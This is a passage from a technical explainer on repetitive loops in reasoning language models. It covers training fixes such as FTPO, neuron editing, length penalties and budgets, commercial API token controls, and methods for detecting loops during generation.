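| Loops in JSON, tables or short lines despite DRY | Add the count term | DRY's costs remain, and writing is about 5% slower |
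| Loops in structured text that also needs calculation or copying | The count term without DRY | Fewer new items in lists, and some copying still fails |
| Missing brackets, commas or quotation marks | Lower the multiplicative penalty to 1.1 or turn it off | Loops may return |
| The same idea in different words | A higher temperature may help, but repetition penalties won't | Answers may get longer without improving |

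## Training a model not to enter loops

Training can change which next step is most probable at the point where a loop would begin. Sampling settings can only work with the probabilities the model produces, and if restating a fact is the most probable next step, it remains so at any temperature. A change made in training applies to everyone who uses the model, including people who run it at temperature 0 and customers of hosted services who can't adjust the sampler.

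However, training against loops doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that can't recall the title of a television episode may stop repeating its wrong answer but still never produce the right one.

Developers have tried to train repetition away since before reasoning models existed. In 2020, Welleck and some of the colleagues who studied endless decoding also proposed unlikelihood training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text, and unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, unless they are the correct next token. Li and colleagues linked repetitive training text to repetitive output, so developers can also clean the data. Pipis and colleagues reduced repetition in their puzzle by training on walks that favoured untried exits. Developers can also give long responses a lower reward,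 but the reward applies to the whole response and doesn't show at which token it went wrong.

### Finding the token that starts the loop

In July 2026, Liquid AI published a narrower method for reasoning models. It uses Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Liquid AI adapted from work on removing overused words from model prose. Each training example changes the model's preferences only at the position where the model starts to repeat itself.

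The developer first makes the model loop, by running it at low temperature on prompts likely to cause trouble, and then finds where the copying begins. Here is the invented verbatim loop from earlier:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. Let me check

The first "Let me check the overlap" is sensible. The second is a repeat, so its first token, "Let", becomes the rejected token. The training example contains the prompt and the response only up to that point.

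The software then keeps up to 20 of the other tokens the model ranked highly at that position, perhaps "The", "Numbers" and "Multiples", as the chosen tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's report on six Arabic-centred models, describes the same procedure in more detail. The procedure keeps a token only if its probability is at least 1% of that of the most likely alternative. This ensures that each alternative was already plausible under the model's predictions, but not that it leads to the right answer.

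Some tokens start far more loops than others. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, one of Liquid AI's small models, five tokens ("the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But") started about 24% of the loops. Good reasoning also needs these words, and training against them thousands of times would damage it. The developer therefore uses a smaller share of the examples for tokens that often start loops. Under the formula in *Jais 3*, a token that started 100 times as many loops as the median token appears only about 25 times as often in the training set.

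### What the training rewards

*Jais 3* also gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let Δ be an alternative's raw score minus the rejected token's score. The loss for that alternative is:

w × log(1 + e^(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ)/2, kept between 0 and 1

The software averages this over all the alternatives in the example. A few values show how it behaves.

| Lead over the rejected token (Δ) | Alternative's probability, relative to the rejected token | Loss |
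|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 times | 4.02 |
| 0 | Equal | 2.13 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.66 |
| 2 or more | At least 7.4 times | 0 |

Training stops raising an alternative token's probability once that token is 7.4 times as probable as the one that opened the loop, because the alternative then adds nothing to the loss.

A second part of the loss preserves the rest of the model's behaviour. It penalizes any change in the scores of tokens outside the example, but the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can move by 0.5 without penalty, and the penalty beyond that is small. Shifting the scores of all tokens outside the example by 1 gives a penalty of 0.4, while shifting all the chosen and rejected scores by 1 gives a penalty of 0.0125.

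If every training example replaced its loop opener with "However", the model would learn to write "However" whenever it got stuck, and that could start the next loop. Spreading the probability over up to 20 alternative tokens makes it less likely that any one of them becomes the new loop opener.

The whole process takes fairly little compute for a small model. For LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI generated 20,000 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, then trained the model for one to two hours on a single GPU.

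### Why longer training makes new loops

Liquid AI stops training when, on average, 35% of the chosen tokens have become more probable than the rejected one. Stopping this early can be enough because greedy decoding avoids the repeat as soon as any one alternative becomes the most probable token. In Liquid AI's experience, stopping there usually cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops.

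This is likely because making some tokens less probable makes others more probable. Liquid AI found that after one round of training, some of the newly favoured tokens could start loops elsewhere in the text. It recommends a second round on the new failures, using examples from the updated model. Further training on the old examples can't correct loops that appeared after those examples were collected, and it moves the model further from the original. In every *Jais 3* run, the harm from unwanted changes grew steadily until training stopped.

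The study that tested Gemma 4 on long factual lists measured the damage in a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-4B. The experiment used 400 new prompts to compare a copy trained with early stopping to one trained on the full set of examples.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Liquid AI's rule | Loops, the researchers' rule | Accuracy on GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 181 | 74 | 88.2% |
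| Stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| Full training | 26 | 23 | 15.4% |

Under the researchers' own rule, full training removed 68 of the 74 original loops and created 17 new ones. The collapse in accuracy is the bigger problem, and loop rates alone don't show it.

### How well it works on small models

In its own tests, Liquid AI reduced the loop rate of the early LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B, the rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models, which Liquid AI attributes to the models reaching answers they could already produce. Liquid AI also developed the method and chose the prompts, so the separate experiment on Qwen3.5-4B is important supporting evidence.

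The loop rate in that experiment also misses many responses that didn't finish. With early stopping, the number of responses that ended naturally rose from 95 to 189 out of 400, so more than half still hit the limit. Of the 181 responses that had looped before training, 113 no longer looped but still didn't finish. The limit was only 4,000 tokens, so these may include normal reasoning that was cut short as well as semantic loops.

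The method also needs enough loops to learn from. When the same researchers applied it to Gemma 4 E4B, they collected only 2,080 examples. The trained model looped on 18 of 96 test responses, as many as before training, with four of the earlier loops gone and four new ones.

### Six models from 0.9B to 375B parameters

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open models, found that long training on agent tasks left the small models prone to loops. The team therefore added a short FTPO stage for the 3.7B and 7B models.

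The Jais Team adapted all six K2-Horizon models to Arabic and used FTPO on each, with the same loss and nearly the same settings. FTPO came after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and before reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own responses. The team measured loop rates on 3,061 prompts that it hadn't used for FTPO, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a limit of 22,000 tokens. The table averages the three temperatures.

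| Model | Before FTPO | After FTPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B, mixture of experts | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This is the best published evidence for the method. The test was large and covered models up to about 100 times the size of those Liquid AI had used. The 375B model improved least, by a factor of three, but it started with the lowest looping rate. FTPO also raised the 7B model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

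Fine-tuning raised the loop rate of all six models, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%, so later training may undo earlier work to reduce looping. The 3.7B and 7B models had already been trained with FTPO to reduce looping as part of K2-Horizon, yet both looped in roughly 10% of responses after the first stage of Arabic training. The comparison doesn't include their loop rates just before that stage, so it's unclear how much of the earlier improvement they lost.

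Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lowered the rates further. It discouraged loops by giving no reward for mathematics or code responses that reached the limit and by penalizing repetition in some other tasks. Every model in the table went through FTPO first, so the table doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would have reduced looping without it.

The team used Liquid AI's loop rule both to collect the training examples and to measure success, so loops that the rule misses could have survived or increased. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same public collections of coding, chat and mathematics requests as the training prompts. Loop rates for Arabic requests may differ. The test also provides little evidence about agents that repeat an action. Other researchers have tried to address that problem with preference training on repeated tool calls.

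### Editing a single neuron

The Gemma 4 researchers also tried to fix loops without training, by changing a few numbers inside the model. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small units called neurons. An active neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the model's internal state, which can make some next tokens more likely.

To find candidates, the researchers switched off one layer at a time during a loop and recorded how far the probability of the repeated token fell. They then estimated the effect of each neuron in the promising layers, edited those with the strongest effects and generated complete responses to see whether the loop came back.

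In Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, changing one neuron seemed to be enough to stop the loops. Reversing the sign of its pattern removed all 13 loops, nearly all in lists of constellations, from 128 responses. Switching neurons off worked less well. Four responses still looped with the three strongest neurons off, because other neurons could keep the same kind of failure going.

The best place to stop the loop was in an earlier layer than the ones where it was easiest to see. The model kept repeating the name of a constellation, which emerged in layers 13 to 15, but removing neurons in one of those layers only made the model settle on a different constellation. The neuron that was useful for stopping the loop was in layer 10. Its effect on any one token was tiny but apparently built up over hundreds of tokens.

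The single-neuron repair mostly failed on new tests. The researchers tried it on 96 further responses to two new prompts and reworded versions of four original ones. The edit removed five loops but introduced three, so the total fell only from six to four. The number of responses that ended naturally dropped from 90 to 81. Edits to more neurons did better in some models, as the table shows.

| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
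|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron | 6 | 4 |
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The three-neuron edit to E4B is the most convincing result, because it beat all five random edits of the same size. In the 26B model, switching off random experts did about as well as switching off the selected ones. The two-neuron edit to E2B stopped most loops but made the model leave more items out of its lists.

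With longer token limits, the edits to the larger models mainly changed how they failed. The researchers ran the 31B model 48 times on three difficult lists, with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The edit cut the number of runs stuck in a detectable loop from 26 to 12. But the number in which the model kept correcting itself until it reached the limit rose from 6 to 26, so fewer runs finished. The edit didn't supply the facts the model lacked.

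The neurons also differ from one loop to the next. Their rankings had little in common even across repeated runs of one prompt, so it is doubtful that these models have a general "loop neuron" to remove. On the 400 Qwen prompts, editing 100 neurons reduced the loops flagged by Liquid AI's rule from 181 to 104, while early-stopped FTPO reduced them to zero. FTPO has much better support as a repair for a model in production, but editing neurons needs no training data and is still useful for testing what sustains a particular loop.

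### What to ask for before relying on a repair

A developer who says that training has fixed looping should be able to show results on prompts that played no part in that training. This is especially important for FTPO, which trains on the exact places where a model looped. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the pseudonymous developer jiguack first reported that the method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on 100 mathematics problems from 61 to 75, but 70 of those problems had supplied training examples. On 153 problems not used in training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, a similar gain, though both scores were lower. The original page had also advised against using the trained model with a larger memory cache, but the new test found the same benefit as with a smaller one. jiguack withdrew both the original result and the advice about the cache.

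Results should cover several temperatures, including the one users will run. Before FTPO, the Jais models looped most at low temperatures, and afterwards their loop rates rose slightly with temperature. The 7B model's loop rate was 18.8% at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6 before FTPO, and between 1.1% and 1.9% at all three tested temperatures afterwards. The Jais Team recommends temperatures of 0.7 for Arabic and 1 for English, both above the range it tested for loops.

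Accuracy scores are necessary to rule out the kind of damage that full training did to Qwen3.5-4B, but they need careful checking. In jiguack's tests, the scoring software turned the correct answer "east" into a blank. It then marked a response that never finished as correct, because its answer was also blank, and marked the trained model's "East" as wrong. This bug affected every problem whose answer was a word. Scores can also change by chance when a model is retrained. Two runs with identical settings scored 66 and 72 on the same 100 problems.

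An evaluator should also measure how many responses ended naturally and how many tokens they used, because a response can be scored as correct even if the model never stopped on its own. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B gave the right answer to 18 of the 153 problems and then kept rechecking it until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

To find new kinds of loop, the developer should run the same prompts before and after training and report both the loops that appeared and those that went away. After training, jiguack's model stopped looping on 46 of 153 problems and started looping on 10 others. Its looping rate fell from 57.5% but was still 34.0%. A second detector, and a person reading some of the unfinished responses, can help catch loops that the training rule doesn't cover.

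A comparison with a repetition penalty is also worth asking for, because a penalty takes almost no effort to try. With an 8,000-token limit, a penalty of 1.1 cut the untrained model's loop rate from 48.4% to 12.4%, while jiguack's recommended trained version still looped on 19.6% of problems. The trained version was more accurate, at 68.0% compared with 63.4% for the untrained model with the penalty. Using both training and the penalty lowered the loop rate to 7.2%.

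## Limiting the length of reasoning

A length limit works against every kind of runaway reasoning, including the semantic loops that repetition penalties miss, because it doesn't depend on what the text contains. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a loop from a long, sound solution. Developers limit reasoning in three main ways, which differ in what they guarantee.

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
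|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in training | Long responses earn less reward, so the model learns to write shorter ones | Nothing about any single response |
| Token budget | The model receives a target length, and may have had training in keeping to it | A target that a response can miss |
| Forced end | Software stops the reasoning at a set point | A maximum length, but not a correct answer |

### A length penalty in training

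*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training reasoning models, gives a simple length penalty. During training, the model writes several responses to each mathematics problem. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns −1, and training then makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. The "soft overlong" penalty is added to this reward. For a response of L tokens, it is:

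- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is more than 20,480

The free length is 16,384 tokens, which is the maximum length of 20,480 minus a margin of 4,096. A response of 18,432 tokens exceeds the free length by 2,048, half the margin, so it loses 0.5.

| Response | Correctness reward | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
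| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 20,480 tokens | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loop that reaches 20,480 tokens | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A correct answer at the maximum length still scores higher than a short wrong one. But extending a response from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens lowers its score by a full point, so continuing raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points.

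The penalty rises gradually because a sudden one, applied to every response that the limit cuts off, can also punish sound reasoning that was merely long. DAPO's developers first tried ignoring cut-off responses, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. Adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. These gains were cumulative, so neither change would necessarily help as much alone, and the developers didn't report loop rates.

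The developers also changed how much each token counts in training. The standard method averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 20,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token response. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and this averaging weakened the training signal against such text. Giving every token equal weight added only one point of accuracy, but the developers found that it made training more stable.

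The full DAPO method may still miss many loops. It drops any problem that the model gets right every time or wrong every time, because training relies on differences in reward between attempts. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem loop, they have no effect on training, and most models loop most often on hard problems. Some later developers left out the length penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, uses three of DAPO's other techniques but not the penalty.

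### Rewarding the shorter of several answers

If the length penalty starts only above a fixed number of tokens, a model could use 16,000 tokens to count the multiples of 3 or 5 without losing any reward. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained Kimi k1.5, its 2025 reasoning model, with a penalty that compares the lengths of responses to the same question. If the correct responses have 2,000, 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, the longest receives a lower reward than the others, even though 9,000 tokens might be reasonable for a harder question.

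*Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this penalty with several successors. ShorterBetter favours responses close in length to the shortest correct one. TOPS has the model answer at several levels of effort, then trains it to prefer the shortest correct answer. In self-rewriting, the paper's own method, the model answers a question four times. If all four answers are correct, the model rewrites its reasoning to make it clearer and answers again from the rewritten version. Training then rewards the correct rewritten responses over the originals. The rewriting instructions don't mention length.

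The table shows the changes in accuracy (in percentage points) and response length, averaged over four tests of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no length penalty | 0.0, −11% | −0.3, −9% | 0.0, −8% |
| Kimi k1.5's penalty | −1.6, −29% | +0.2, −39% | 0.0, −33% |
| ShorterBetter | −0.5, −26% | −1.3, −37% | −0.2, −31% |
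| TOPS | −2.3, −35% | −2.5, −45% | −0.4, −42% |
| Self-rewriting | −0.7, −35% | +0.4, −45% | +0.6, −46% |

Self-rewriting gave the best combination of accuracy and length on the two larger models. The accuracy gain on the 8B model is too small to mean much. It came mostly from a two-point rise on GPQA Diamond, about four of 198 questions, while the score on the mathematics test fell by one point. There is better evidence that the model could do as well, or almost as well, with about half the reasoning.

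The method's effect on loops is less clear. Yao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, grade the reasoning for four flaws, including repeating a thought without adding anything new. The 8B model's overall grade rose from 72.1 to 79.3, but they didn't count responses that never finished. The method rewrites reasoning only on questions the model already answers reliably, so the problems most likely to cause loops get ordinary training.

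### Training a model to keep to a budget

Both kinds of penalty fix the model's habits for everyone. A user who wants a quick answer to one question and a thorough answer to the next needs a length that can change with each request. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5B model to follow instructions such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." They chose the requested lengths at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and used this reward:

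(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 in either direction. If the user asks for 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, the same as a correct answer of 3,000. This version of the model therefore has a reason to pad easy answers. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as a maximum:

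(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (0.5 + α × (requested length − actual length)), with the second part kept between 0 and 1

Here α sets how quickly the reward changes with length. A correct answer of exactly the requested length earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. L1-Max matched the accuracy of a similar model trained without length control. It often used far fewer tokens than the exact-length version, in the best case about half as many.

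The exact-length reward subtracts 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens that a loop runs past the requested length. But the maximum-length reward gives 0 to every wrong or missing answer, so a loop that runs to the limit scores the same as a short wrong answer.

On mathematics, the exact-length model's average response was within about 3% of the requested length, but responses that are too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning questions unlike those in training, the extra training reduced this error from 31% to 17%. Training a model to follow a length budget can thus make the average response length fairly predictable, but any one response may still run well over the budget.

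The method also works as part of a larger training programme. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps, then with the maximum-length reward for about 100 more. Token budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384.

### Ending the reasoning by force

Software can enforce a reasoning budget regardless of the model's training. In budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with their s1 model in 2025, the software counts the reasoning tokens and ends the reasoning when they reach the budget. It then inserts words such as "Final Answer", so the model has to answer from what it has written so far. If the model ends its reasoning too early, the software can insert "Wait" to make it continue.

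Here is how a forced end might look on the invented verbatim loop:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. Final Answer:

The model might now subtract the 6 shared multiples and give 47, or it might just add the two numbers and give 53. With an ordinary token limit, the user would get nothing. The answer needs a limit too, because a model can loop while presenting it, as the Phi-4 models did on the AIME problems. An operator with a total limit of 32,000 tokens might end the reasoning at 30,000 and leave 2,000 for the answer.

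Forcing a model to stop reasoning works best when it already has its answer and keeps checking it. In the pruning study by Nguyen and colleagues, many unfinished outputs already contained the answer. Stopping the model halfway through a calculation is likely to give a worse result. Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to a model closely related to their own model, L1, and it scored 20 to 25 points below L1 at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Those budgets are very small for a reasoning model, and budget forcing gained more than L1 from each increase in length, so the gap should narrow at larger budgets.

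Early exit is a more flexible version, in which software ends the reasoning once the answer seems ready. For example, the software could prompt the model for a trial answer every 1,000 tokens and stop when three in a row agree. This would save tokens when the model keeps rechecking its answer to an easy question. But the trial answers can agree and still be wrong, because a model may make the same mistake on every attempt. Early exit then only uses fewer tokens to reach the wrong answer. If the trial answers keep changing, the rule never takes effect, so the operator still needs a token limit.

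Both methods require the operator to intervene during the reasoning. This is straightforward with an open model, but customers of hosted services have to rely on the controls the developer provides.

### Controls on commercial models

The main commercial developers now offer both a hard limit on the length of each response and a softer setting for how much the model should reason.

| Developer | Hard limit on a response | Requests to the model |
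|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | Effort level, task budget |
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens` | Reasoning effort |
| Google | `max_output_tokens` | Thinking level, or a thinking budget on Gemini 2.5 |

In all three cases, the hard limit covers both the reasoning and the answer and reserves no tokens for the answer. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the infrastructure enforces the limit without changing how the model divides up its thinking. Google therefore advises customers who want to save money to lower the thinking level instead of setting a small limit.

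Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says customers don't set a thinking budget for its current models. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and thinking has no set length at the highest level. Google's thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 is numeric but only a soft limit, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, and Gemini 3 and later models use levels instead. OpenAI says its effort setting guides how much the model thinks.

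Anthropic warns that the same effort level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 also defaults to medium effort, while earlier Opus models default to high. An operator who changes models should therefore measure token use again. Prompting a model to think less is even less reliable than setting an effort level. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction "Answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

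For agents, Anthropic offers a task budget, which is closer to a trained budget. It gives the model a running count of the tokens left for the whole task, including tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the budget as advisory because the model may exceed it to finish an action. The document suggests measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that 99% of tasks stay within. Anthropic also offers an enforced spending cap for sessions on its managed agent platform (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*).

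In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes used more than 60,000 thinking tokens on trivial prompts. The user attributed this to the "low" thinking setting but had added it partway through the job, so some of the spikes may have come before the change. Other users have reported responses that used the whole limit on reasoning and contained no answer. These reports cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Reasoning hit max reasoning limit no response returned via API/Codex*.

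Sometimes the fault is in the service's software. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user found that setting a token limit through one of OpenAI's interfaces made GPT-5.4 reason even when reasoning was turned off. The model used all the allowed tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Someone else reproduced the problem and found that OpenAI's newer interface handled the same settings correctly. Sending a short test request and checking the number of reasoning tokens would catch a fault like this.

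### Choosing a token limit

Suppose that ordinary answers average 8,000 tokens, that 5% of requests loop, and that the limit is 64,000. The mean use per request is:

0.95 × 8,000 + 0.05 × 64,000 = 7,600 + 3,200 = 10,800 tokens

Loops are 5% of the requests but use 30% of the tokens. The next table shows the effect of doubling or halving the limit.

| Token limit | Mean tokens per request | Share used by loops |
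|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 14,000 | 46% |
| 64,000 | 10,800 | 30% |
| 32,000 | 9,200 | 17% |

Halving the limit from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens saves about 15% of all tokens but cuts off every sound answer longer than the new limit. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many such answers there are and how valuable they are.

In 1,000 requests, the higher limit lets 50 loops run for another 32,000 tokens each. That is 1.6 million extra tokens, or $16 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. If 10 of the 1,000 requests have sound answers between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long, the higher limit costs $1.60 in wasted tokens for each answer it saves. Completing each of those answers also costs up to 32 cents more. For a programmer waiting for a bug fix, this is probably a good deal. If only one request in 1,000 needs the higher limit, the waste is $16 per answer, and the lower limit looks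 better for most uses.

To find out how many responses need more tokens to finish than a proposed limit allows, an operator has to run a sample with a much higher limit. Logs from a system with a 32,000-token limit can't show which responses would have finished within 40,000. The operator should also count how many answers are correct, because the extra responses that finish under the higher limit may be wrong.

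Another option is to start with the 32,000 limit and retry any response that reaches it with a limit of 64,000. A looping request then uses 32,000 tokens on the first attempt, plus 64,000 if it loops again or about 8,000 if it doesn't. If fewer than 43% of the retries loop again, looping requests use fewer tokens on average than they would in a single attempt with a 64,000 limit, and more of them produce answers. Sound answers that need more than 32,000 tokens use more in total, because the first attempt is wasted. The retry should change something, such as the temperature or the prompt, or it may repeat the loop.

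When a response hits the limit, Anthropic recommends raising the limit if the task needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if it didn't. Reading a few of the cut-off responses first, if the provider shows them, helps with this choice.

### Stopping too soon

A model can also stop reasoning before it has solved the problem. Yao and colleagues use the term "under-thinking" for skipping or oversimplifying a difficult part of a problem. Pressure to be brief can make this more likely. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check at low effort. In the comparison of training methods, TOPS shortened the 4B model's responses by 45% but lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

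The best-known report of premature stopping concerns GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In late June 2026, the developer vguptaa45 opened issue 30364 in the Codex repository on GitHub after examining local records of 390,195 responses from 865 sessions. According to the blog post *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens*, 3,363 of those responses used exactly 516 reasoning tokens, and others clustered at 1,034 and 1,552.

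The post gives GPT-5.5's rate as 44%, but that is the share only among responses that used at least 516 reasoning tokens. By the same measure, the rate was 19.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2. Among all GPT-5.5 responses in the records, the share was about 3.7%.

The post also presents the problem as getting worse, citing a monthly rate that rose from 0.11% in February to 53.3% in May, then fell to 35.8% in June. But GPT-5.5 arrived in Codex only in April (*GPT-5.5 Drops*, 2026), so the earlier figures must come from other models. Much of the rise could reflect the developer's switch to GPT-5.5.

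A Hacker News user then ran one hard problem ten times. The four attempts that used exactly 516 reasoning tokens were all wrong, and the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 were all right. If stopping at 516 tokens had nothing to do with accuracy, the chance that the four wrong answers would be exactly the four short ones is 1 in 210. So the short attempts probably failed because they were short, but ten runs of one problem can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

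The cause is unknown. All three clusters lie just above multiples of 512 and are exactly 518 tokens apart, which would be unlikely if the model stopped only when it had finished reasoning. Some commenters suggested that OpenAI's system assigns reasoning in fixed blocks and gives too few to problems it classifies as easy. They also reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restored longer reasoning. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the model had learned in training to stop at certain lengths. The developer who opened the issue didn't claim to have proved hidden truncation, and OpenAI had given no official explanation by 9 July. The evidence for how widespread the pattern was comes from one user's logs.

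Operators can look for the same pattern in their own records by plotting how many responses used each number of reasoning tokens. An average would hide a spike at one length, and the stop reason may look normal because the model did give an answer. If a spike appears, they can then compare the accuracy of those responses with that of longer responses to the same prompts, since many short responses may just be answers to easy questions.

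## Detecting a loop while the model is writing

A length limit stops a loop only after the loop has used all the tokens the limit allows. Software that checks the output as the model writes can act sooner, but the operator has to decide what counts as a loop and how the software should respond. These decisions depend on each other because a false alarm wastes some tokens if the software restarts the request, but leaves the customer without an answer if the software returns an error.

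### The price of a false alarm

Suppose an ordinary answer takes 8,000 tokens, the limit is 32,000, and an alarm goes off at token 6,000. Restarting saves 26,000 tokens if the model is looping, but wastes the 6,000 already written if it was about to finish. With these invented numbers, restarting saves tokens on average when more than about 19% of alarms are correct, because 0.19 × 26,000 roughly equals 0.81 × 6,000.

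Nineteen percent is harder to beat than it sounds. Most requests don't loop, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the detector is right about most responses.

Some repetition also ends by itself. Wolf and colleagues note that going back to a rejected step wastes effort but doesn't always prevent a correct answer. Waiting for a few more repeats makes an alarm more reliable, and the only downside is the extra tokens. But Chen and Wang showed that waiting for the model to recover is pointless once top-p sampling has locked every position in the loop.

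### Matching repeated text

The detectors that use the least compute compare the end of the output with what came just before it. vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, has one built in, but it is off by default. According to vLLM's *sampling params*, the operator sets the shortest and longest pattern to look for, in tokens, and how many times it must repeat. With a repeat count of three and the shortest pattern left at one token, a run of zeros in a correct number could set it off.

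Jha, who traced a heavily pruned model's loops to the removed experts, used a stricter rule. Every 256 characters, the software checks whether the reply ends in a repeating unit of up to 6,000 characters. The last five units' worth of text, or the last 200 characters if that is longer, must match the text one unit earlier. A long paragraph therefore has to appear six times in a row. "Let me check the overlap." is 26 characters with its space, so the 200-character minimum applies and it needs about nine copies.

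Among saved replies to programming problems, this rule would have stopped 72 of the 74 that ran to the token limit, at a median of 6,003 tokens. It would also have stopped 2 of 360 replies that went on to pass. If 5% of requests loop, those rates give about 49 real alarms and 5 false ones per 1,000 requests, far above the break-even point. Jha chose the rule using these same replies, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. The rule would also stop a model that was correctly copying a text many times.

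Requiring back-to-back copies matters because a rule that counts repeated phrases anywhere in the output would flag much correct reasoning. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) found that recurring short phrases covered more than 60% of the text even in correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

Text matching needs no access to the model, so a customer of a hosted service can use it if the service sends the reasoning as the model writes it. It can miss semantic loops, where the model repeats the same ideas in different words.

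### Watching for a collapse in uncertainty

Another sign of a loop is a drop in the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It is the sum of each token's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 have an entropy of 1.13. If one token has 0.9999 and another has the rest, the entropy is about 0.001. Duan and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply towards zero when exact repetition began.

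But low entropy can also mean that the next token is easy, as when a model copies a formula or closes a bracket. LoopGuard, the method from Xu and colleagues that removes repeated text from a model's working memory, therefore combines three signals over the last 256 tokens:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its size.
- The top token's probability has stayed above 0.9 for about six steps.

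The software intervenes only when at least two signals agree and there is evidence that the repetition is persisting. A version that used only the confidence signal intervened more often, yet 35.4% of its outputs still looped, compared with 1.3% for the full method.

One statistic that doesn't work for detecting loops adds the logarithm of the chosen token's probability to the entropy at that step, keeps a running total, and raises an alarm if the total drifts too far from zero. In the four-token example, the most likely token contributes −0.60 + 1.13 = 0.53, and the least likely contributes −2.53 + 1.13, or about −1.39. Weighted by their probabilities, the four possible contributions average exactly zero. This is true whatever the probabilities are, so the total measures only whether the sampler is choosing tokens according to those probabilities. In a loop, the log-probability and the entropy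 are both close to zero, so the total barely moves. When Ettifouri and colleagues ran this monitor on simulated token streams, it raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy ones and only 42% of the confident loops.

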